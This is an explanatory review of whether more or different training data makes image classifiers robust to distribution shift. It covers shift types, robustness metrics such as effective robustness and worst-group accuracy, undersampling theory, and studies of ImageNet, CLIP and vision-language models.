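# Does more training data make classifiers robust to distribution shift? Scaling, group imbalance and the theory of undersampling

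## Distribution shift, robustness and what counts as more data

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a species to a photograph of a bird or a diagnosis to a chest X-ray. Machine-learning methods build classifiers from training data, which consists of inputs paired with their correct labels. A classifier trained on more examples usually makes fewer mistakes on new examples of the same kind. Distribution shift is a difference between the distributions that produce the training data and the test data. It can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner or a disease becomes more common. A classifier is robust to a shift if it stays accurate despite it. Whether more training data also makes a classifier more robust depends on which data is added.

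Learning theory's standard guarantee about more data applies only when training and test data come from the same distribution. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) describes the standard setting, in which every training example is drawn independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) gives the usual form of the guarantee. If a family of candidate classifiers is learnable, then for any tolerance ε and confidence 1 − δ there is a sample size m₀ such that training on m₀ or more examples will, with probability at least 1 − δ, yield a classifier whose error on new draws from the same distribution is within ε of the lowest in the family, whatever that distribution is. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention differing training and test distributions as a case outside the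 standard assumptions.

Without some assumption linking the training and test distributions, there is no guarantee of how well a classifier will perform after a shift. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips. A classifier with 1% error before the flip has 99% error after it, and extra training data from before the flip makes this worse, because lowering the original error raises the new one. Real shifts are seldom this extreme, and Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that out-of-distribution accuracy (on test data from a different distribution) mostly rises with in-distribution accuracy (on held-out data drawn like the training set). The effect of extra data could plausibly range from a large benefit to some harm.

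### Kinds of shift

Label shift occurs when class proportions change between training and test while the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays in August, when 0.1% of the patients have the disease, and then used during a winter outbreak. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both seasons, but the most likely diagnosis for a given X-ray may change. Suppose a shadow on the lung is 20 times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with this shadow has about a 2% chance of pneumonia when the prevalence is 0.1%, but about a 51% chance when it is 5%, which makes "pneumonia" the better guess. A classifier that still relies on the August rate will miss such cases.

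Under group-covariate shift, the mix of groups changes between training and test, while the probability of a label given the input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work after dark. Brightness and contrast change, but a pedestrian should still be labelled a pedestrian. If the training set contains a few night-time images, daytime is the majority group and night the minority group. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) studies this setting, with many training examples from one group, few from the other, and equal numbers of each in the test data. It sets up label shift in the same way, with the two classes as the groups.

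A spurious correlation is commonly defined as a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in the test data, though usage varies (*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, 2024). The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds placed on new backgrounds, introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. Bird type and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

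These categories overlap. Chatterji and colleagues count Waterbirds as group-covariate shift, which is reasonable because the bird in the picture determines the label, whatever the background. Dive into Deep Learning points out that when the input fully determines the label, the assumptions behind label shift and covariate shift can both hold.

### Measuring robustness

The simplest measure of robustness is the gap, which is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy. It can mislead because a model with a smaller gap can be less accurate on the shifted data. On a balanced two-class problem, a classifier that guesses at random scores 50% on both tests and has no gap. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a more realistic example, in which one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another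 falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but its gap is 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, and it reveals failures that average accuracy can hide. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training images, so on a test set with the same mix a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on the dataset, it fitted the training images perfectly and reached 97.3% average test accuracy, but only 60.0% on its worst group. Someone must define the groups before worst-group accuracy can be measured. With two groups, the error on a balanced test set is the mean of the two group errors, so it lies between half the worst-group error and the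 full worst-group error. A theorem about balanced test data therefore also constrains worst-group error.

Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to separate robustness from general competence. They fitted a curve, β, through the results of standard models, predicting out-of-distribution accuracy from in-distribution accuracy. A model's effective robustness is whatever it achieves above the curve:

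effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline as

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) and expit is its inverse.

The fit is a straight line after each accuracy is converted to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The regression gives w and b.

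In an invented example, let w = 1 and b = −ln 2, so that the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, so the baseline predicts 66.7% accuracy on the shifted test set. At 90%, odds of 9 to 1 become 4.5 to 1, and the prediction is 81.8%. The shifted test set contains two groups of equal size. Model A is the starting point, and B and C are two attempts to improve it.

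| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Gap | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 66.7% | 13.3 | 66.7% | 0 | 63% |
| B | 90.0% | 81.8% | 8.2 | 81.8% | 0 | 74% |
| C | 80.0% | 72.0% | 8.0 | 66.7% | +5.3 | 50% |

Model B beats A on both tests and has a much smaller gap, but its effective robustness is zero because the baseline predicts this result for any model at 90%. Model C is above the baseline, with the smallest gap and the highest effective robustness of the three. But it also has the lowest accuracy on its weaker group, at 50%, and its 94% accuracy on the other group raises its average. Someone who had to use one of these models on the shifted data would probably pick B.

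Such disagreements also occur in practice. Taori and colleagues took models whose training included deliberately perturbed images and tested them on video frames chosen to make classifiers fail. The models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but among those with the common ResNet-50 design, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy that an intervention causes, and say that a useful method should improve both.

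Effective robustness can also mislead when the models being compared were trained on different data. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images from the web. The shifted test set was ImageNetV2, a later replication of ImageNet's own test set. When ImageNet was the in-distribution test, the YFCC models mostly appeared more robust. When a YFCC test set was used instead, the result reversed for the same models. A model does relatively poorly on a test set unlike its training data, so the baseline predicts a lower accuracy for it under the shift, and its actual accuracy looks better by comparison. Shi and colleagues therefore predict out-of-distribution accuracy from both in-distribution accuracies at once, fitting a plane instead of a line. Under that measure, much of the apparent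 advantage disappears. The baseline also needs a stable trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can break that trend or make it slope downwards.

### Three meanings of "more data"

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority group, and there is a budget to label 1,000 more.

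Collecting more data from the same source will give roughly the old mix, for a total of about 1,800 majority and 200 minority examples. Learning theory covers this case, and in-distribution error should fall. The ratio between the groups hasn't changed, but the minority count has doubled, so if worst-group accuracy improves, the gain may come mostly from the 100 new minority examples rather than the 900 new majority examples.

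One can instead collect data from new sources, such as another hospital, country or website. These may supply conditions that the original data lacked, but they may also introduce new spurious correlations. Dive into Deep Learning recounts how a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. Telling the sick from the healthy became nearly trivial, because the two groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else. The student samples made the dataset larger and more varied, but a classifier that learned those differences would have been useless on real patients.

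One can instead use the whole budget on the minority group and finish with groups of 900 and 1,100 examples. This requires knowing which group is short of examples and finding more of them, and finding more may be the hard part for a rare disease.

A finding about one kind of added data is weak evidence about another, and studies often combine two kinds. Taori and colleagues, for example, report that training on "larger and more diverse datasets" was the main exception to a run of failed interventions. That phrase covers both quantity and variety, and comparing finished models cannot easily separate their effects.

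### Rebalancing without new data

If no new labels are available, one can still change how much each group counts in training. Undersampling means discarding majority examples at random until the groups are equal in size. In the set of 900 majority and 100 minority examples, this discards 800 majority examples, four fifths of the data, and leaves 200 for training. Chatterji and colleagues note that the remaining examples are a fair sample from a balanced test distribution, so the shift no longer biases the classifier.

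Importance weighting keeps all 1,000 examples and gives minority examples more weight in the training loss, which is the average penalty for mistakes that the classifier is trained to minimise. The usual weight is a group's share of the test data divided by its share of the training data. For a balanced test set, that is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for each majority example and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for each minority example. One minority mistake then adds as much to the loss as nine majority mistakes, and each group carries half the total weight. Lipton and colleagues apply the same ratio to classes under label shift, and most of their paper is about estimating it when the test labels are unknown.

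A small calculation suggests that the examples undersampling discards may be less useful than they seem. If so, importance weighting, which corrects the imbalance and keeps every example, has less of an advantage than it appears to. Suppose we use the data to estimate a fixed classifier's error on a balanced population, and assume that individual mistakes have the same variance, σ², in both groups. The estimate is the average of the two group error rates, so its variance is a quarter of the sum of their variances.

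- After undersampling: ¼(σ²/100 + σ²/100) = σ²/200.
- With importance weighting on all 1,000 examples: ¼(σ²/900 + σ²/100) = σ²/360.
- With importance weighting and an unlimited supply of majority examples: ¼(0 + σ²/100) = σ²/400.

The full 1,000 examples are therefore equivalent to a balanced sample of 360, and adding more majority examples can't raise that above 400. Adding 100 minority examples would raise it to about 655. Training is harder than evaluating a single classifier because it has to choose among many, and this arithmetic can't show how well it will choose. Chatterji and colleagues study this harder problem using minimax excess risk, which is how far the best algorithm falls short of the ideal classifier on the hardest problem in a given class.

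## Comparisons across hundreds of existing models

Researchers have released hundreds of trained image classifiers, and testing them takes much less computation than training new ones. Several studies have therefore run large collections of them on shifted test sets to see whether the models with more training data do better. But because these models were not planned as an experiment, a model with more training data often also has a newer design, a different training method and more carefully chosen images, any of which could change its robustness.

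### The near-linear trend on ImageNet

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which they described as 100 times the size of earlier comparisons. Of these models, 78 were trained on the standard ImageNet training set of just over a million photographs, with no technique added for robustness. Another 30 were trained on far more data, such as a billion Instagram images, and most of the rest used some technique meant to improve robustness. Many of the conditions were artificial, such as added blur or noise, but seven of the shifts used only unmodified images. These seven include ImageNetV2, sets of video frames, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in a variety of scenes.

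For the standard models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on the shifted sets very well. With both accuracies converted to log-odds, a straight line accounted for essentially all the variation on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00), 95% of it on ObjectNet and on one set of video frames, and 83% on a second set of video frames. The models ranged from AlexNet, an early deep network, to the much more accurate EfficientNet. Better designs raised accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, but the models still followed the same line. Models on the line still lose accuracy under the shift, and the images themselves don't seem to be the cause, since people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

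The trend depends partly on how a test set was built. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

Among the more accurate models, those furthest above the line had mostly been trained on extra data, but they weren't far above it. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 had 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several trained on the billion Instagram images had 1.5. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which used 300 million images from Google's internal JFT collection, had 1.1. This model gave the largest improvement on ImageNetV2, where its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6, a reduction of about an eighth.

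The amount of training data alone doesn't explain these results. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million JFT images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. NoisyStudent differed from it in design and training method, including self-training, in which a model learns partly from labels produced by another model. The network with an effective robustness of 2.1 points was trained on the smallest image collection of the four.

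Extra data was associated with much larger gains on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. The best model trained on extra data had 29.1 points of effective robustness, though again some gained much less.

To test the effect of data quantity more directly, Taori and colleagues also trained models on subsets of ImageNet. They randomly cut the training set by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and tested the models on ImageNetV2. In a second set of runs, they kept only 500, 250 or 125 of the categories and tested every model on the same 125. Larger training sets gave higher accuracy in both cases, but effective robustness did not change.

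Extra data from the same source only moved the models up the line, like model B in the earlier example. Taori and colleagues note that random subsets of one collection may not reflect how datasets grow in practice, since new images often come from new sources. They also suggest that extra data might improve robustness only once accuracy on the original distribution is close to its ceiling, and all their subsets were smaller than ImageNet.

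### Comparing models trained on different data

Models trained with CLIP, a method from OpenAI, appeared far above the ImageNet line. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, usually collected from the web. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. It can do this for new categories without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification.

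As with the YFCC models, the size of this advantage depends on which in-distribution test is used. Shi and colleagues downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web images, and compared them with the ImageNet baseline. The models had 39.8 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R and 38.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. These figures fell to 7.5 and −1.3 when the baseline also included accuracy on a LAION test set.

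Fitting this second baseline required models whose two in-distribution accuracies varied at least partly independently. Shi and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet and LAION and on mixtures of the two in varying proportions, then did the same with ImageNet and YFCC. LAION and YFCC have captions but no category labels, so the researchers made test sets from them by matching the captions to ImageNet category names. Each comparison used more than 100 models and four shifted test sets.

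| Models | Average effective robustness, ImageNet baseline only | Average effective robustness, both baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |

Adding the second accuracy also improved the predictions greatly in some cases. Among the models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, ImageNet accuracy alone accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, and the two accuracies together accounted for 98%. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are not more robust than standard classifiers after controlling for accuracy on both kinds of data.

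Web data may still help even if that conclusion is right. CLIP models trained on large web collections can be very accurate on drawings and paintings, whichever baseline they are compared with. If a web collection includes many drawings, it may raise accuracy on both the web test set and the sketches, and controlling for accuracy on the web test set would then remove some of the data's benefit from the comparison. Shi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the usual shifted test sets are still out of distribution for models trained on very large collections. Their result is therefore evidence against a special robustness in CLIP models, but it doesn't establish how much broad training data improves accuracy under a shift.

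The method also requires knowing what each model trained on, which rules out models with private training data.

### Accuracy in different parts of the world

High accuracy on sketches or on a second version of ImageNet may be a poor predictor of accuracy on photographs of ordinary homes in other countries. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on two collections of photographs of household objects. DollarStreet has 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six regions. The people who live in the homes took and labelled the pictures, and both collections have roughly equal numbers from each region.

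Accuracy on DollarStreet also rose almost linearly with accuracy on ImageNet (r² = 0.93). But for each point gained on ImageNet, models gained only 0.53 points on DollarStreet, compared with 1.18 on ImageNetV2 and an average of 1.44 on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

Regional gaps did not close as models improved. On DollarStreet, ResNets were on average 14.5 points more accurate in Europe, the best region, than in Africa, the worst. For the best CLIP model, the gap was 17.0 points. On GeoDE, the corresponding gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. Richards and colleagues found that the DollarStreet gap more than tripled between the weakest models and the best. Accuracy improved in Africa at little more than half the rate in Europe. On GeoDE, the two rates were much closer, and higher ImageNet accuracy did not predict a smaller gap.

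The gap may have tripled partly because it is measured in percentage points. Suppose the odds of a correct answer in Africa are always half those in Europe. A weak model with 10% accuracy in Europe would have 5.3% in Africa, and a stronger one with 40% in Europe would have 25%. The gap would grow from 4.7 points to 15 with no change in the relative odds. Accuracy on DollarStreet was low enough for this to matter, with one standard network averaging 23%. ResNets already had a gap of 14.5 points, so much of the increase must occur among the weakest models, whose low accuracy in every region limits how large the gap can be.

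Richards and colleagues also plotted the regional gap against model size and against the amount of training data, over a range of more than 200 million images. On average the gap was wider for larger datasets and models, but the error bars were too large to establish a trend. This is fair evidence that extra data did little to reduce the gap, and weak evidence that it made the gap worse.

### Data size and model size in 194 vision-language models

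A much larger study of worst-group accuracy gives more support to the idea that more data helps. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that, like CLIP, link images with text. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Between them, they were trained on 24 datasets, which ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

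ImageNet measured overall accuracy, and two other test sets measured resistance to spurious correlations. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell whether a person has blonde hair. Gender is the misleading feature, and accuracy is usually lowest for blonde men. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Its makers pasted pictures of cars onto backgrounds and added a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, so the background and the object are both misleading features. Car type, background and object define eight groups, and the hard cases include a pickup on a city street next to a traffic light. The models did all three tasks zero-shot, so whatever they had learned about gender or backgrounds came from their earlier training.

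The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the models' rankings on two measures. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means that one measure tends neither to rise nor to fall with the other.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
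| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Model size predicted ImageNet accuracy better than the amount of training data did. On UrbanCars, however, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the amount of data kept most of its predictive power. ImageNet accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars poorly. Two models with about 83% accuracy on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%.

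These correlations partly contradict the view that quantity adds nothing to robustness, but models with more data were also more accurate overall, and that could account for some of the relationship. One can allow for this with a partial correlation, which removes the part of a relationship that a third measure explains. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, uses this method to compare results on different shifted test sets after removing the effect of in-distribution performance. Write D for the amount of data, R for worst-group accuracy and I for ImageNet accuracy, and let r be the correlation between each pair. The partial correlation is

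(r_DR − r_DI · r_IR) / √((1 − r_DI²)(1 − r_IR²)).

The partial correlation for UrbanCars is (0.41 − 0.59 × 0.27) / √((1 − 0.59²)(1 − 0.27²)), or about 0.32, and for CelebA it is about 0.29. With parameter count in place of data, it is about −0.19 for UrbanCars and 0.03 for CelebA. So among models with similar ImageNet accuracy, those with more training data still tended to do better on their worst group, but those with more parameters did not.

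Sarridis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they split the UrbanCars images by how many of the features were misleading. When the background and the second object both matched the car, accuracy had a correlation of 0.52 with parameter count and 0.53 with the amount of data. When both conflicted with the car, the correlation with parameter count fell to 0.16, while the correlation with data was 0.54. They attribute this to larger models making more use of context, which helps only when the context points to the right answer.

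The wording of the text descriptions mattered somewhat. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the tests with 80 different templates, the correlation between the amount of training data and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose to 0.49. The correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy rose to 0.19, which is weak but no longer close to zero.

They also compared models that differed in size but shared the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares into which these models divide an image before processing it). This gave 26 pairs from 11 sets of models. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26, by an average of 2.6 points. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was lower in 16 pairs, with an average change of −0.6 points. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was higher in 12 pairs, lower in 13 and unchanged in one, with an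 average change of −4.2 points.

The average decline on UrbanCars came entirely from SigLIP and SigLIP2, two model families trained on WebLI, Google's multilingual collection of web images. The larger model did worse by an average of 14.9 points in their nine pairs and better by an average of 1.5 points in the other 17. Results also varied widely within families. Four CLIP models of increasing size, all trained on LAION-2B, had worst-group accuracies of 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. The matched pairs show that using a larger model doesn't reliably improve worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, but they don't show that it generally does harm.

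### Curated and unfiltered data

Sarridis and colleagues argue that the quality of the training data matters as well as its quantity. In their most striking comparison, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they classify as unfiltered. They attribute this gap of about 25 points to "curation alone".

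Other rows in the same results make that hard to accept. Each figure below is an average over at least three models.

| Training data | Selection | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool-13M | Unfiltered | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool-128M | Unfiltered | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| CommonPool-1B | Unfiltered | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
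| CommonPool-12.8B | Unfiltered | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| DataComp-1B | Filtered | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| LAION-2B | Loosely filtered | 71.8% | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| DFN-2B | Curated | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| DFNDR-2B | Curated, then "reinforced" | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Unfiltered | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |

DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B are filtered and unfiltered datasets that Sarridis and colleagues treat as equal in scale. Models trained on the filtered version scored 23 points higher on ImageNet and 28 points higher on CelebA, but the average on UrbanCars was 62.0% for both versions. Models trained on DFN-2B, a curated dataset about the same size as DFNDR-2B, averaged 62.8% on UrbanCars, almost the same as those trained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B. DFNDR-2B's high score therefore seems to require more than careful data selection. DFNDR-2B adds a processing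 step called dataset reinforcement, and it was developed together with MobileCLIP2, a family of models that averaged 80.1% on UrbanCars. This comparison can't separate the effects of the dataset, the extra step and the model design.

The four CommonPool rows help show the effect of data quantity, since each unfiltered pool is larger than the last. Between 13 million and 1 billion samples, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose by about 41 points. With 12.8 billion it was no higher, although ImageNet accuracy rose by another 21 points and CelebA worst-group accuracy by 29. Chance accuracy on UrbanCars is about 50%, so the models trained on the two smallest pools did worse than chance on their weakest group. Part of the overall correlation with data size may come from such models, which had learned too little to do the task at all. The correlation may therefore be less informative about whether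 going from 1 billion samples to 10 billion would help.

Richards and colleagues also report two results that favour choosing data carefully. DINOv2, a model of moderate size trained on automatically curated data, had the smallest regional gap on GeoDE of all 98 models, at 2.5 points, though its gap on DollarStreet was still large. For the second result, they retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained network on DollarStreet images.

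| Test set | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Regional gap before | Regional gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 23.5% | 76.8% | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| GeoDE | 65.4% | 77.0% | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

The DollarStreet figures overstate the gain in robustness, because after retraining the test images came from the same source as the training images. GeoDE is a better test because other researchers had collected it separately, and the regional gap there still fell by two thirds. DollarStreet has only 38,000 images in total, far fewer than the web collections, so in this case the right images helped more than a very large number of others. However, GeoDE also shows household objects from around the world, so the result may not extend to less similar shifts.

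Evidence from medicine supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) tested large models for microscope images of tissue by changing the images' pixels or staining. Correlations between parameter count and robustness ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 across datasets. The study attributes robustness to diverse training data and model design instead. But a weak correlation with size doesn't show what else is responsible, and several of the smaller models performed poorly.

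Ideally, the effect of data quantity would be measured by comparing models of the same design trained on different amounts of similar data. Sarridis and colleagues' results on patch size allow nearly this comparison, since they include base-size CLIP models trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, which has five times as many image-text pairs.

| Patch size | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
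|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | LAION-400M | 68.0% | 77.4% | 66.4% |
| 16 pixels | LAION-2B | 70.2% | 81.1% | 67.2% |
| 32 pixels | LAION-400M | 61.6% | 81.9% | 52.0% |
| 32 pixels | LAION-2B | 66.1% | 80.3% | 66.0% |

The models with more data were better on ImageNet at both patch sizes. On UrbanCars they were 14 points better with large patches and less than one point better with small ones, and on CelebA they were better at one patch size and worse at the other. The amount of data may not be the only difference between the models, since the comparison does not hold computing time fixed and those with more data may also have trained for longer.

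## Training experiments that vary the amount and source of data

Researchers who train their own models can change the training data while keeping the model design and training method fixed, which avoids most of the confounding that affects comparisons of finished models. But training is expensive, so most of these experiments use much smaller datasets than those used to train the largest public models.

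### Testing the explanations for CLIP's robustness

OpenAI's first CLIP models lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lost about 12. No earlier training technique had produced such an improvement, but the CLIP models differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. OpenAI trained them on 400 million web images with captions instead of category labels, and used text prompts for classification. It also used a contrastive loss, which rewards a model for representing an image and its own caption similarly and mismatched pairs differently. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered each of these differences as a possible cause of the improvement.

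Testing the effect of captions requires images with both captions and category labels. ImageNet has only labels, but many of its photographs came from the website Flickr. The ImageNet-Captions dataset adds back the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training images, and this text names the correct category for 94% of them. One network learned to match these images with their captions, and another, with the same image-processing part, learned to predict the labels. Since both networks saw the same images, any difference in robustness had to come from the captions or the loss. On most of the shifted test sets, the two followed roughly the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models.

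The network trained on captions reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the one trained on labels. Fang and colleagues also tried starting training from the text-processing part of OpenAI's CLIP, to test whether the robustness benefit came from the much larger set of captions it had learned from. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues then removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned images from YFCC. CLIP models trained on this set do appear robust. They started with a network trained on the images alone using SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches differently altered copies of the same image. They then searched the captions for ImageNet category names and used the matches as labels for further training, which gave them 1.7 million labelled images, about 11% of the set. The resulting classifier had 35.7%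 accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions had 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust given their ImageNet accuracy.

Two of the other explanations, contrastive training and the choice of prompts, also failed. Three contrastive methods applied to ImageNet images produced little or no effective robustness. More than a hundred combinations of prompt wordings and category names changed accuracy considerably, but any that increased effective robustness did so by lowering accuracy. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses also increased effective robustness in this way.

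The evidence on dataset size is weaker, because Fang and colleagues ran no new experiment on it. They relied on earlier findings by Taori and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues that training on random subsets leaves effective robustness unchanged. OpenAI's training set for CLIP has about 300 times as many images as ImageNet, so applying this result to CLIP requires a long extrapolation.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was the main cause. But they measured robustness against the ImageNet baseline, and most of the YFCC models' advantage disappeared under Shi and colleagues' two-part baseline. The gain may therefore mostly reflect better accuracy on images unlike those in ImageNet. Fang and colleagues did not identify which property of the web images mattered.

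### Mixing web sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether combining several data sources gives a model the strengths of each. They used 5 million to 15 million image-text pairs from each of six collections: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions, RedCaps (from the discussion site Reddit), Shutterstock (a stock-photo site) and WIT (from Wikipedia). They trained CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 design.

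No source was best on every test set. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, while those trained on RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources fell on the same line. The carefully curated Wikipedia data did not consistently produce more robust models than sources with minimal filtering.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The results fell on a line between the lines for 15 million pairs from each source alone. As the proportions changed, the mixture's line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Training on all 30 million pairs produced nearly the same line as the 15-million mixture. Ordinary image classifiers trained on mixtures of two labelled datasets followed the same pattern. For any given shift, then, the mixture had less effective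 robustness than the better of its two sources.

A simplified mathematical model explains how this can happen. It has two classes, and each dataset has a direction, θ, along which the classes differ. A linear classifier estimates this direction from noisy training examples. In the limit of many examples and many features, Nguyen and colleagues obtain

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = cos(θ_test, θ_train) · ρ_test · ρ_train · √(n/d) / ξ.

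Here Φ⁻¹ converts accuracy to a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84.1% becomes 1. The cosine measures how well the training and test directions line up. Each ρ is the strength of a dataset's signal relative to its noise, n is the number of training examples, d is the number of features, and ξ depends on the training method. Dividing the formula for the shifted test by the formula for the original test gives the slope of the line:

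slope = [cos(θ_shifted, θ_train) · ρ_shifted] / [cos(θ_original, θ_train) · ρ_original].

The number of examples cancels. More examples from the same source therefore improve both accuracies but leave the model on the same line.

When the training set combines two sources, the classifier's direction is on average the mean of the two sources' directions, weighted by their numbers of examples. Suppose sources A and B both have a cosine of 0.5 with the original test, but with the shifted test A has a cosine of 0.2 and B has 0.4. If the two tests are equally noisy, the slopes are 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. If the two classes are also equally far apart in A and B, an equal mixture has a slope of 0.6. A mixture can never have a higher slope than its better source.

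The formula also gives accuracies. In this invented example, both sources are equally noisy, and n examples from either are enough for 84.1% accuracy on the original test.

| Training data | Slope | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| n examples from A | 0.4 | 84.1% | 65.5% |
| n examples from B | 0.8 | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| n/2 from A and n/2 from B | 0.6 | 84.1% | 72.6% |
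| n from A and n from B | 0.6 | 92.1% | 80.2% |
| 2n examples from B | 0.8 | 92.1% | 87.1% |

Replacing half of B with A lowers accuracy on the shifted test by about 6 points. But adding A to all of B raises accuracy slightly, from 78.8% to 80.2%, even though effective robustness falls. Adding A may therefore still help someone who has run out of examples from B, but adding more of B is much better if it is available.

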